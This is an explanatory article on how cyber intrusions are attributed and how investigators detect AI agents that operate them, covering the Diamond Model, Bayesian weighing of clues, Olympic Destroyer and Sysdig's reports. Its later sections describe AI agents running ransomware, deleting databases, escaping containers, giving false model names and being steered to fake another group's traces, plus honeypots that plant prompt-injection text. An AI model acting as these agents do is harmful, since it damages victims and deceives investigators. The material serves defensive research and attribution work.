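# Attributing and classifying AI-driven cyber intrusions

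## How intrusions are attributed and attackers classified

Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible for an intrusion, stated with a degree of confidence. Security companies, police forces and intelligence agencies base these judgements on the traces an intruder leaves, the records of internet companies and sometimes secret sources. They usually also say whether they think the attacker was a state, a criminal group or political activists. AI agents now carry out part or all of some intrusions, and investigators study these cases with methods they developed for human hackers.

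Herbert Lin describes an ordinary case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Bill, who works in the personnel department of a large defence contractor, finds that a spreadsheet of his colleagues' addresses and salaries is missing. Network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted the file the evening before. Susan denies deleting it. She may have forgotten, or she may be lying. Someone may have tricked her into deleting the file, or got into the system and posed as her. The investigators have to determine whether anyone meant harm and, if so, whether the person who appears responsible really is.

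### Machine, person and responsible party

Lin uses a story to illustrate the three kinds of answer that the question "who did it?" can have. An attacker takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has broken into Karen's computer from a machine in Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior figure in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan mentioned to Sergey that something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but they did not talk about hacking.

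Attributing an intrusion to a machine means finding the computers it passed through. For example, investigators take the internet (IP) address of Karen's computer from the victim's system, subpoena her internet provider for her name, and search her computer under a warrant. There they find a program that regularly contacts an address in Greece. Tracing can fail at any step, because a provider keeps its logs only briefly or because the next computer is in a country that refuses to help.

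Attributing an intrusion to a person means showing who pressed the keys. Technical traces alone cannot establish this, since the intruder may have used someone else's stolen password. Lin compares the problem to a road death in which the police know whose car it was but not who was driving.

Attribution to the party ultimately responsible means identifying whom George was acting for. One could argue for Greece, where he was located, China, the crime group or Russia. Investigators cannot choose between these on forensic evidence alone. States accept responsibility for their armed forces, but they have no equally clear agreement about hackers whose boss has a friend in the security service. This kind of attribution therefore depends on policy and politics as well as facts.

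Whom or what an investigator needs to identify depends on the purpose. Blocking an attack in progress requires identifying only the machine, but an arrest requires identifying a person, and a diplomatic protest requires identifying a state. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) draws a similar distinction between the "operator", who does the hacking, and the "customer", who stands to benefit and may also be the operator. From here on, "operator" means the person or organisation that directed the intrusion or deployed the agent that carried it out, and "sponsor" means the state or other body on whose behalf the operator works.

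### The usual evidence

Most investigations start with the infrastructure the attacker worked through, such as servers, IP addresses and domain names. Analysts call these and other concrete traces, such as files and account names, indicators of compromise. They are easy to collect but can mislead, because the machines that a victim sees often belong to an unwitting third party. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades the credibility of each piece of evidence from 1 ("confirmed") to 5 ("improbable"), and uses 6 for evidence that can't be judged. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and can quickly change hands. An analyst may raise the grade if, for instance, the address is written into the malware itself and the server behind it is still active. Domain registrations also help, even when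 they are false, because a person who invents names and addresses may repeat the same misspellings.

Malware code is another source of evidence. Analysts can easily check whether two files match exactly, but they also compare structure, borrowed libraries and unusual functions, which can point to a common developer even after the files have changed. However, a shared feature does not prove that two files have the same author. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, with the same encryption flaws, and traces the flaws to templates produced by the unrestricted AI model WormGPT. Analysts also have less malware to study as intruders turn to stolen passwords and legitimate software. According to the same report, 82% of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020.

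Analysts therefore rely more on behaviour. They call an attacker's working habits tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and describe them using ATT&CK, a public, numbered catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A tactic is an aim, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing (T1566). The catalogue also lists known groups and the techniques analysts have seen each of them use, so investigators can compare a new intrusion with old ones. Unit 42's *Novel Technique to Detect Cloud Threat Actor Operations* applies this idea to cloud services, matching security alerts to catalogue entries to recognise known groups. But the entries are broad, and a great many attackers send phishing emails, so before treating several intrusions as one group's work, Unit 42 examines the specific commands, tools and settings, and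 whether they change gradually, as one team's methods would.

An attacker's language and working hours hint at where they are. The keyboard setting of their computer is a common but weak clue, since many people work in several languages. Timestamps collected over months can reveal what analysts call a pattern of life. An operator who starts at nine, breaks for lunch and keeps the public holidays of one country is probably in that country. Typing rhythm can even single out an individual. But as Lin points out, a typing rhythm, like a fingerprint, can identify someone by name only if there is a database to compare it with. Without one, investigators can tell only that the same unknown person was there twice.

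The choice of victims can indicate motive. Attacks on several foreign ministries suggest espionage, and attacks that lock files at several hospitals suggest extortion. Analysts have to rule out the possibility that the victims were hit only because they all ran the same vulnerable software. They also have to rule out a false flag, in which the attacker plants evidence to shift the blame to someone else.

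Intelligence sources can provide evidence that forensics cannot. In Lin's story, an American agency that has secretly infiltrated a Chinese hacker forum finds George asking there about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack. Monitoring equipment already in place on an adversary's networks reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. Outsiders can seldom check such evidence.

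Few clues are decisive alone, so attribution depends on how many independent clues agree. The standard example is a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on a group it named APT1. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled, long-running group that usually has ties to a state.) As Lin retells it, Mandiant traced intrusions between 2006 and 2013 to blocks of IP addresses in Shanghai. In most of the hackers' remote sessions, the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The industries they stole from matched those China had named as strategic. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army worked in the same area, had a similar mission, and was recruiting English speakers with computer skills. Mandiant had high confidence that APT1 belonged with Unit 61398. It could describe several online personas but was not certain of anyone's real name, and it conceded one other possibility, that a secret,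 well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

### From traces to a named group

Analysts rarely begin with a suspect. They begin by asking which intrusions belong together, and the Diamond Model gives them a common form for the answer. In every intrusion event, an adversary uses some capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Caltagirone and colleagues draw these as the four corners of a diamond and write each event as a list of pairs, a feature and the analyst's confidence in it:

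E = ⟨⟨adversary, confidence⟩, ⟨capability, confidence⟩, ⟨infrastructure, confidence⟩, ⟨victim, confidence⟩, …⟩

The rest of the list includes the time, the phase of the attack and its result. The adversary entry is usually empty when someone discovers the event. Analysts fill the gaps by following the edges of the diamond, for example from a piece of malware to the server it contacts, and from that server to other victims whose machines contact it. Events that share enough features form a group.

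Unit 42 has published its steps for naming such a group. The lowest level is the activity cluster, a set of intrusions that seem to share an operator not yet named. Unit 42 normally requires at least two related events and a written reason to think the link is more than coincidence, but it does not need to know who was behind them. For example, it would be enough if one bank received a phishing email with a malicious attachment, a second bank found the identical file on its network, and a researcher's blog connected the file with a suspected phishing campaign. The cluster gets a label such as CL-STA-0001, in which the middle tag gives the suspected motive: STA for state, CRI for crime, MIX for both, UNK for unknown.

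A cluster becomes a temporary group when analysts are confident that a single actor is behind it, usually after at least six months of observation. The wait helps them avoid grouping unrelated attackers who happened to exploit the same weakness in the same week. A permanent name requires high confidence, several items of evidence for every corner of the diamond and support from more than one reliable source. A review board from several research teams also checks the findings. The process can be slow. According to the security company Anvilogic, Unit 42 first wrote about one espionage group as CL-STA-0043 in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024 and only later named it Phantom Taurus. TrendAI, another security company, uses a similar process, weighting the evidence and assigning a temporary name before a final one.

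Many firms borrow the US intelligence services' scale for rating confidence in a judgement. Sophos, a British security company, defines high confidence as good reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps, few assumptions, a low chance of deception and some thought given to alternatives. The judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks that quality or corroboration. Confidence describes how good the evidence is, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* adds that the American standard expresses probability separately, in phrases ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and forbids analysts to mix the two in one sentence. Neither confidence nor probability is equivalent to the standard of proof in a court.

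### The three classes and their names

Analysts usually sort attackers into three broad classes, nation-state, criminal and hacktivist, based on who backs the operator and what the operator wants. Microsoft's definition of a nation-state actor, as quoted in gHacks' *Microsoft's new naming convention for threat groups*, covers anyone working for or under the direction of a state programme, "irrespective of whether for espionage, financial gain, or retribution". Criminals work for money without state direction, and hacktivists attack for a political or social cause. Sponsorship takes precedence over motive, so North Korean groups that steal cryptocurrency count as state actors. Some cases fall between classes, and Unit 42 tags these MIX.

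An attacker's techniques are a poor guide to its class, such as state or criminal. CrowdStrike found state and criminal groups using the same kind of fake login page to get into Microsoft 365 accounts. One criminal group, GRACEFUL SPIDER, repeatedly exploits software flaws that the makers do not yet know about, a practice often associated with states. An attacker's AI tools are also a poor guide to its class. In early October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign in which an attacker the company did not name used an AI-driven tool to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a group the company ties to China was using the same tool.

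Firms often give attacker groups names that show their class. CrowdStrike, which tracks 281 groups, assigns an animal to each of fifteen countries and uses SPIDER for crime and JACKAL for hacktivists. Microsoft uses weather terms. Google had inherited two systems, one from Mandiant and one from its own Threat Analysis Group. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) announced a single replacement. Each new name has two words, and the second gives the country or motive (Amir, 2026, *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats*).

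| Origin or motive | CrowdStrike | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | BEAR | Blizzard | RELIC |
| China | PANDA | Typhoon | CASTLE |
| Iran | KITTEN | Sandstorm | ION |
| North Korea | CHOLLIMA | Sleet | NEPTUNE |
| Crime | SPIDER | Tempest | COMET |

The three classes are a convention that not all firms follow. Microsoft's list, as reported by gHacks, has no family for hacktivists but has one for private companies that conduct or sell hacking (Tsunami) and one for influence operations (Flood). Microsoft names a group it cannot yet classify with the word Storm and a four-digit number.

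Each security firm names the groups it observes, so one group can have many names. Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452 are all the same Russian actor. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint table matching their names for the same groups. According to ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names*, the two firms had by then matched more than 80 groups, including the one Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon and CrowdStrike calls Vanguard Panda. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says the effort is not an attempt to create a single standard. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that he doubted all other vendors would follow. He also said that having different names is useful because it leaves room for disagreement over attributions, which are often subjective.

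### What a class is for

Defenders classify attackers mainly to help them guess what comes next. An extortion gang will probably try to lock files and demand money within days, while an espionage group may quietly read email for a year. Unit 42 warns that a wrong label can lead organisations to spend on the wrong protections.

Governments use attribution to choose their response to an intrusion. A July 2026 bulletin from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, gives two examples. The hackers who attacked Transport for London in 2024, at a cost of £29 million, went to prison. When the EU formally attributed the 2019–2020 attack on Austria's foreign ministry to Turla, a group with links to Russia, Austria summoned the Russian ambassador. Governments can also impose sanctions, but only on a named person or body. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that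 only some official attributions mention evidence and that few state a level of confidence.

Courts and insurers also rely on how attackers are classified. Under American law, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents (Eichensehr, 2020). In lawsuits over data breaches, judges have assumed that hackers are criminals seeking to commit fraud, which makes harm to customers seem more likely than if a spy agency had taken the files. Attribution can also determine whether a company's cyber insurance pays out. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks and to set out how insurer and customer will agree on which state was responsible.

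### Terms for intrusions that involve AI

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and choose its next step. The code and tools around the model are its scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a goal, runs each command the model proposes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command. The same model can behave quite differently in different scaffolds. An operator may write a scaffold or download one.

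An intrusion is AI-assisted if people choose the steps and use AI for some of them. Most of the examples in CrowdStrike's report for 2025 are of this kind. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group, used AI to generate fake personas, and the criminal group RENAISSANCE SPIDER used it to translate its lures. In an AI-operated intrusion, an agent chooses and carries out most of the steps. There is no sharp line between the two, and how much the people did is often disputed. People may need to contribute less and less. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the following year. The security company Sysdig has proposed the term "agentic threat actor" for operators whose attack capability comes from an agent.

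In an AI-operated intrusion, no person is at the keyboard as George was. The keyboard language, typing rhythm and lunch break may all be missing, and investigators need to find whoever started the agent.

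## How evidence is weighed when an AI agent did the work

Suppose a company discovers that someone copied its customer database, and its security team suspects an AI agent. To identify who was responsible, investigators have to connect the copying to an agent, the agent to a model session, the session to an account, the account to a person and, if that person was working for someone else, the person to a sponsor. Different organisations hold the evidence for each link.

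### The chain from action to sponsor

| Link | Who can see it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | The victim, in its own logs | A person running scripts may leave similar traces |
| Agent to model session | Nobody alone: the victim sees the actions and the AI provider sees the session | The operator hosts the model, or the provider has deleted its log |
| Session to account | The AI provider | The account belongs to a reseller with many customers |
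| Account to person | The provider, payment companies, and police with a court order | A false name, a stolen login or an anonymous payment |
| Person to sponsor | Intelligence agencies, sometimes | A state works through outsiders |

Linking an agent to a session is a step that ordinary intrusions don't involve. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that this link is hard to make because the evidence is split between the victim and the AI provider. The victim has the commands, the network traffic and the addresses they came from, but none of these identifies the provider, let alone the customer. The provider logs what each account sent to the model and what came back, but it doesn't see what the agent's tools do or know which sessions to examine. Fingerprinting methods can sometimes identify the model behind a piece of text, but not the account, since many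 customers use the same model. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, there is no provider log, and investigators have to trace the person through servers, payments or informants.

The last two links are much as they were before AI. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a case in which Nathaniel Hartley, an analyst at CrowdStrike, established both while tracking an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album, which had a folder labelled "office", showed military hats and a Shanghai building that was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Few operators are so careless, and a state can also hide its role by delegating the work to people outside government, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses.

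Each link in the chain adds doubt. If investigators are 90% sure of each of the five links, given the ones before it, they are only 59% sure of the whole chain. But they do not always need every link. An intercepted phone call in which an official orders the intrusion would connect the action directly to the sponsor, even if nobody found the account.

### How much a clue is worth

Investigators usually infer a link from clues. The weight of a clue depends on how often it would appear if the suspect were responsible, compared with how often it would appear if someone else were. Statisticians call the first figure divided by the second the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, an investigator who starts with some odds that group A is responsible should multiply them by this ratio:

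odds after the clue = odds before the clue × P(clue if A did it) / P(clue if someone else did it)

Suppose that before looking at the attacker's methods, analysts put the odds that group A is responsible for an intrusion at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then find a pattern of behaviour that appears in 60% of A's intrusions and 10% of everyone else's. The pattern is six times as common in A's intrusions, so the odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such intrusions, A would be behind 20, of which 12 would show the pattern. Others would be behind 80, of which 8 would show it. A would therefore be responsible for 12 of the 20 intrusions with the pattern, or 60%.

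If many attackers start using the same agent, and it produces the pattern in 50% of other groups' intrusions, the ratio falls to 1.2 even though Group A has not changed. Finding the pattern then raises the probability only from 20% to about 23%. Its absence also becomes less informative, lowering the probability to about 17% instead of 10%.

Analysts knew long before AI agents that rare code can be very useful for identifying an intruder, while some code is so common in intrusions that it hardly helps (Rid and Buchanan). Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents will make intruders' behaviour less distinctive, like common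 code, because agents with the same training data and tools tend to run the same scans and command sequences, whoever deployed them.

In a real case nobody knows the 60% or the 10%. Rid and Buchanan are wary of putting numbers on attribution for this reason, and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". They think even the Diamond Model's notation may suggest more precision than analysts have. The arithmetic still helps check an argument. An analyst who says "this is how group A works" has given only half of the ratio, and a colleague can ask how many others now work that way.

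### Clues with a common cause

Investigators combine clues by multiplying their ratios, but only if the clues are independent. For example, three clues might each have a ratio of 3: the order in which the intruder explored the network, the style of the scripts and the way the intruder named files. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which would raise the probability that group A is responsible from 20% to 87%.

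If one model produced all three, they amount to a single clue. Analysts who know the order of exploration could predict the scripts and the file names, whoever the operator was. The second and third clues then each have a ratio of 1, the combined ratio is 3, and the probability rises only to 43%. Many cases will fall in between, for example if the model wrote the scripts but the operator specified the file names.

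Human intruders' habits can also have a common cause, such as a shared training course. But a model can generate a lot of material in one intrusion, so a long list of matches may look like strong corroboration when it shows only that two intruders used the same model. Where the operator rented a server has little to do with which model they used, so it can add more to the case than another ten matching scripts.

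### Olympic Destroyer

A clue also carries different weight if someone planted it. On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the gates and lifts at a ski resort.

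Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts how people blamed three different countries over the following weeks. One security company reported links to Chinese groups, others saw similarities to the North Korean group Lazarus, and the Washington Post, quoting unnamed US officials, blamed Russian military spies. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) did not name a culprit, and suggested that overlaps with so many unrelated groups might indicate a false flag.

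Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found what looked like proof against North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record, called the Rich header, into most programs they build, listing the tools used. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file Kaspersky had seen.

Some of Kaspersky's researchers still doubted that Lazarus was responsible, because Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters and the password here was "123", and because Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. So they compared the header with the program itself. Kaspersky's *The devil’s in the Rich header* describes this check. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came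 out, and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a second version of the wiper, built less than two hours after the attack began, with a genuine header. The attackers had apparently been in a hurry and forgotten to forge this one.

Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk concluded, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). Two and a half years later, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). No court has tested those charges. In the same month as the charges, the UK government accused the GRU of trying to pass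 itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers (*UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). Britain's cyber security agency expressed "high confidence" that the GRU was responsible, according to SecurityWeek.

Another attacker could have copied the header, so it was not decisive even though only Lazarus had ever produced it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a different attacker had a 5% chance of planting it. The likelihood ratio could then be at most 1 / 0.05 = 20, however perfect the match, and a starting probability of 20% that Lazarus was responsible could rise to at most 83%. If a forger who planted the header would also have planted several other Lazarus traits, the same limit would apply to all of them together.

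### Why agents could make deception cheaper

A convincing false flag used to take skill and patience. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer knew about an undocumented header that few analysts examined, but they got the password wrong and forgot the header in a later version. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, argues in the company's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* that an operator could instead tell an agent to prefer another group's techniques, naming habits, working hours and infrastructure. The agent could do this consistently across many victims, or it could vary its behaviour from one victim to the next so that analysts never see a stable pattern. Kasabji calls this "attribution poisoning".

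Balassone and colleagues go further, writing that false flags become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access". They base this on an experiment in which agents imitated five state groups. However, the agents began their attacks in much the same way whichever group they imitated, which suggests that attackers who look alike by accident may be a more immediate problem than good forgeries.

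Some of the clues that AI agents could weaken most were never strong. Rid and Buchanan noted in 2014 that working hours and language settings were easy to fake. Analysts used them anyway, partly because keeping up a false routine for months is tedious for people, a constraint that doesn't apply to software.

A forger can copy only what it knows about, so details that analysts have never published should keep more of their weight as evidence. This is a reason to keep such details secret, and Rid and Buchanan accept that attackers learn from publicised mistakes. They still favour publishing more, because outsiders can then test an attribution and add their own evidence.

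### What agents leave behind and what they do not touch

Agents may also leave new traces. Kasabji suggests studying how an agent makes decisions, such as how many times it fails before changing its approach, or when it asks a person for permission. But these habits may come from the model or the scaffold rather than the operator. A scaffold's quirks are weak evidence about who used it if anyone can download it, but stronger evidence if the operator wrote it and shares it with nobody, like the rare code in Stuxnet and Duqu.

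People still choose the victim, what to steal and how much risk to accept. As Kasabji argues, these choices may matter more for attribution as individual commands matter less, although several states may want the same files.

Operators also still have to obtain servers and, unless they host the model themselves, an account with an AI provider. In the Olympic Destroyer case, Kaspersky traced a control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria. The reseller's customer had used an encrypted email account and an address in Norway. The Norwegian address belonged to a service that hides its users' locations and accepts bitcoin. A related web domain had a contact address in Sweden, and the same email address appeared in the records of a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Kaspersky passed the details to the police, who can demand records that a private company cannot.

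Governments can also use evidence beyond digital traces. When intruders stole files from the US Defense Department and other agencies in the late 1990s, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, investigators began with digital traces and then used intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI agent that imitates another group's commands does not alter overhead images or informants' memories. Because such evidence is largely independent of anything the model produced, analysts can give it full weight.

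These methods are limited mainly by how much work they take. Chocron and colleagues consider them sufficient for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single well-supported attribution takes weeks of an analyst's time. They think agents could help by gathering and comparing evidence, proposing suspects and pointing out where the evidence is weak or contradictory.

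### How sure is sure enough

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than as solved or unsolved, and they expect certainty to fall as the questions become more political. Log files may show exactly how an intruder got in, while the intruder's motive remains a hypothesis. How far investigators get depends on skill, time and money, and governments commit more of all three when the damage is greater. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", in the sense that governments also decide when the evidence is good enough to act on.

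How certain an attribution needs to be depends on the planned response. A 60% chance that group A is responsible is enough for a company deciding whether to look for A's usual next move, but a poor basis for sanctions. Axios noted in *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) that wrongly blaming North Korea for the Olympic attack could have led to sanctions or even war. But governments under pressure may have to decide before investigators have finished.

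High stakes can also distort judgement. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the destructive 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered it, even if the evidence did not fully support that conclusion. In the terms used above, they would start with high odds. If they began at 80% and found a clue with a ratio of only 1.2, they would end at 83%, and might think the clue had led them to a conclusion they had almost reached before finding it.

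## How investigators tell that an AI agent was operating

Before investigators can connect an agent to a model session or an account, they have to establish that an agent was operating. The commands in the victim's logs could have other sources. A person may have pasted in code from a chatbot. A conventional script, perhaps written with a model's help, may have run a fixed list of steps. Someone may even have imitated an agent to hide how closely they were involved.

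Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, has published several attempts to rule these out. The first intrusion in which it detected an agent took place on 10 May 2026 and went from an exposed web application to a full copy of an internal database in under an hour. Its reports on two later cases, on 29 May and in late June, explain why its researchers thought an agent was responsible.

### The JADEPUFFER attack

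Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for the operator behind the June extortion attack and classes it as an agentic threat actor. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case in which a language model drove a ransomware operation "end-to-end".

The intruder used a flaw that had been public for more than a year to break into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, and set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every half hour. It then used an administrator's password to log in to its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note in the database and then deleted whole databases. The script displayed its randomly generated encryption key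 once and did not save it, so according to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Sysdig could follow all this because the intruder sent its commands through the Langflow server, so Sysdig had each command and its time, but nothing from the operator's side. The server was probably a decoy. Clark does not call it one, but the report mentions text planted for the intruder to find and a "jail" that captured the intruder's files. Clark offers four lines of evidence that an agent issued the commands.

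### Code that explains itself

The scripts were full of plain-English notes on the purpose of each step. One introduced a list of "high-ROI" databases to delete, meaning those with the best return on effort. Another described one database as the largest and marked it for deletion too. Clark argues that people do not annotate throwaway commands like this, but models do by default.

The notes are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence of who or what ran it. A person who pasted code from a chatbot would have pasted the notes as well, and anyone trying to imitate an agent could get similar notes by asking a model for a script. The likelihood ratio (see the previous section) between an agent and a person with a chatbot is therefore close to 1. The notes do count against a script written in advance, because some refer to things the intruder could have learned only during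 the attack, such as which of the victim's databases was largest.

Investigators also cannot assume the notes are accurate. According to one note, the intruder had already backed up the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

### A correction in 31 seconds

The second line of evidence is how quickly the intruder fixed its mistakes. The clearest example came when it tried to give itself an administrator account on the victim's configuration service.

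| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the account |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the service's default password and prepared a simpler one for the new account |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again, processing the password in a different way |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

Clark thinks the first attempt failed because the script called a helper program that did not run, so the service stored a blank instead of the password. The intruder sent a correction 31 seconds after the failed login, with 15 lines of code that no longer relied on that program. Clark says a person would need much longer to read the error, work out the cause and write the fix. The report gives no measurements of how long people take, but the claim is plausible. The intruder sent its next command 12 seconds after the failure and the correction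 19 seconds after that, which leaves little time to copy a result into a chatbot, wait for an answer and paste it back.

A conventional script could easily have been as fast, but the intruder also fitted each correction to the fault, which is evidence against a script. When a storage service replied in a different data format from the one requested, the next command read the new format. When the intruder failed to delete a database because other data depended on it, the next command switched off the check that had blocked the deletion, and switched it back on afterwards. A programmer could have prepared for any one of these problems, but would have had to foresee all of them.

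Human supervision is harder to rule out. Many agents can show each proposed command to a user and wait for approval, and 12 seconds is plenty of time to press a key. Truesec's *AI Used in Ransomware Attack* argues that there is too little information to tell whether an agent acted alone or a person used an AI tool and evaluated each step before giving new instructions. The timings make close supervision unlikely during this sequence, but it is the only one for which Clark gives times to the second, and a person could have intervened between other sequences. If someone merely approved whatever the agent proposed, that would make little difference to the classification, because the agent would still have chosen the steps.

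### Text that only a reader would understand

Clark's third line of evidence is that the intruder came across text planted on the target and responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened in several sessions, weeks apart. Clark does not reveal the text or the response, which may help keep the test secret from future attackers but prevents outsiders from checking the evidence. Such a response would be strong evidence against an ordinary script, which cannot understand a sentence, but it does not by itself distinguish an agent from a person.

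Sysdig disclosed more about the planted text in its case of 29 May. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder that broke out of a container, the isolated environment in which an application runs, and took control of the machine underneath. The intruder then copied the passwords and keys that the application's whole cluster of machines relied on. Clark says two signals established that an agent was responsible.

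One sign was that the intruder responded to planted text. An error message contained a hidden reference to another address on the server, and the intruder requested that address. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over the reference. The intruder's software also echoed back an instruction that would have been invisible on a person's screen. The echo is weak evidence of an agent, since any program that copies its raw input would do the same. The request is stronger evidence, although some conventional tools also follow every address they find.

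The other signal was the form of the commands. The intruder sent its scripts in encoded pieces, after testing the method with the words "hello" and "world". It also put labels between the results of different checks so that software could separate them. Clark recognised the labels from other intrusions attributed to agents, but Sysdig had made those attributions itself, so the comparison is partly circular. Careful programmers also test their tools and label their output, and Clark does not say how often human intruders do so. A better reason to suspect an agent is that the intruder chose each new way of breaking out based on the result of the last attempt.

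### Combining planted text with timing

In an earlier experiment, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used planted text and response times together to distinguish AI agents from scripts and people. They put decoy servers on the internet and hid messages for language models in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. One message described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would fail this test, but a person could pass it, so they also measured how quickly the intruder responded. Their own test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically took less than 1.7 seconds. Speed alone would not have identified an agent, because most of the ordinary automated attacks on the decoys were just as fast.

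In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight may have involved an agent. In one session the intruder followed the planted instructions and responded in a median of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests. In another the intruder followed the instructions but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

By that standard JADEPUFFER would have looked human during the sequence in the table, since its commands were 11 to 19 seconds apart. Those gaps look fast because of how much new code the intruder produced in them. Investigators therefore need to compare the time an intruder took with the work it did. A fixed threshold in seconds soon goes out of date as models and tasks change.

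Planted instructions are also becoming less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that these instructions often fail against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and alert the agent that it is in a trap. An agent may ignore planted text because it has recognised the trap, so investigators can no longer infer much from the lack of a response.

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that need no hidden instructions. One offers the intruder a set of keys, but first requires it to name the model it is running on and write a short record of the change it wants to make. In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false name, usually that of an older model no longer in service. Of the 15 models tested, 13 gave the name of the same 2024 version of Claude at least once. The decoy therefore rejects names on a list of common false answers and, if no credible name remains,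 compares the intruder's writing with samples from known models. This procedure picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, depending on the decoy. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

Identifying the scaffold requires different tests, because the scaffold influences what the agent writes less than the model does. A decoy can leave a request unanswered and measure how long the intruder waits, since scaffolds differ in how long they let a command run before cutting it off. It can also supply a password and check whether the intruder later tries a shortened version, because some scaffolds hide part of a password before the model sees it. Using such tests, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four scaffolds was in use in 92% of runs.

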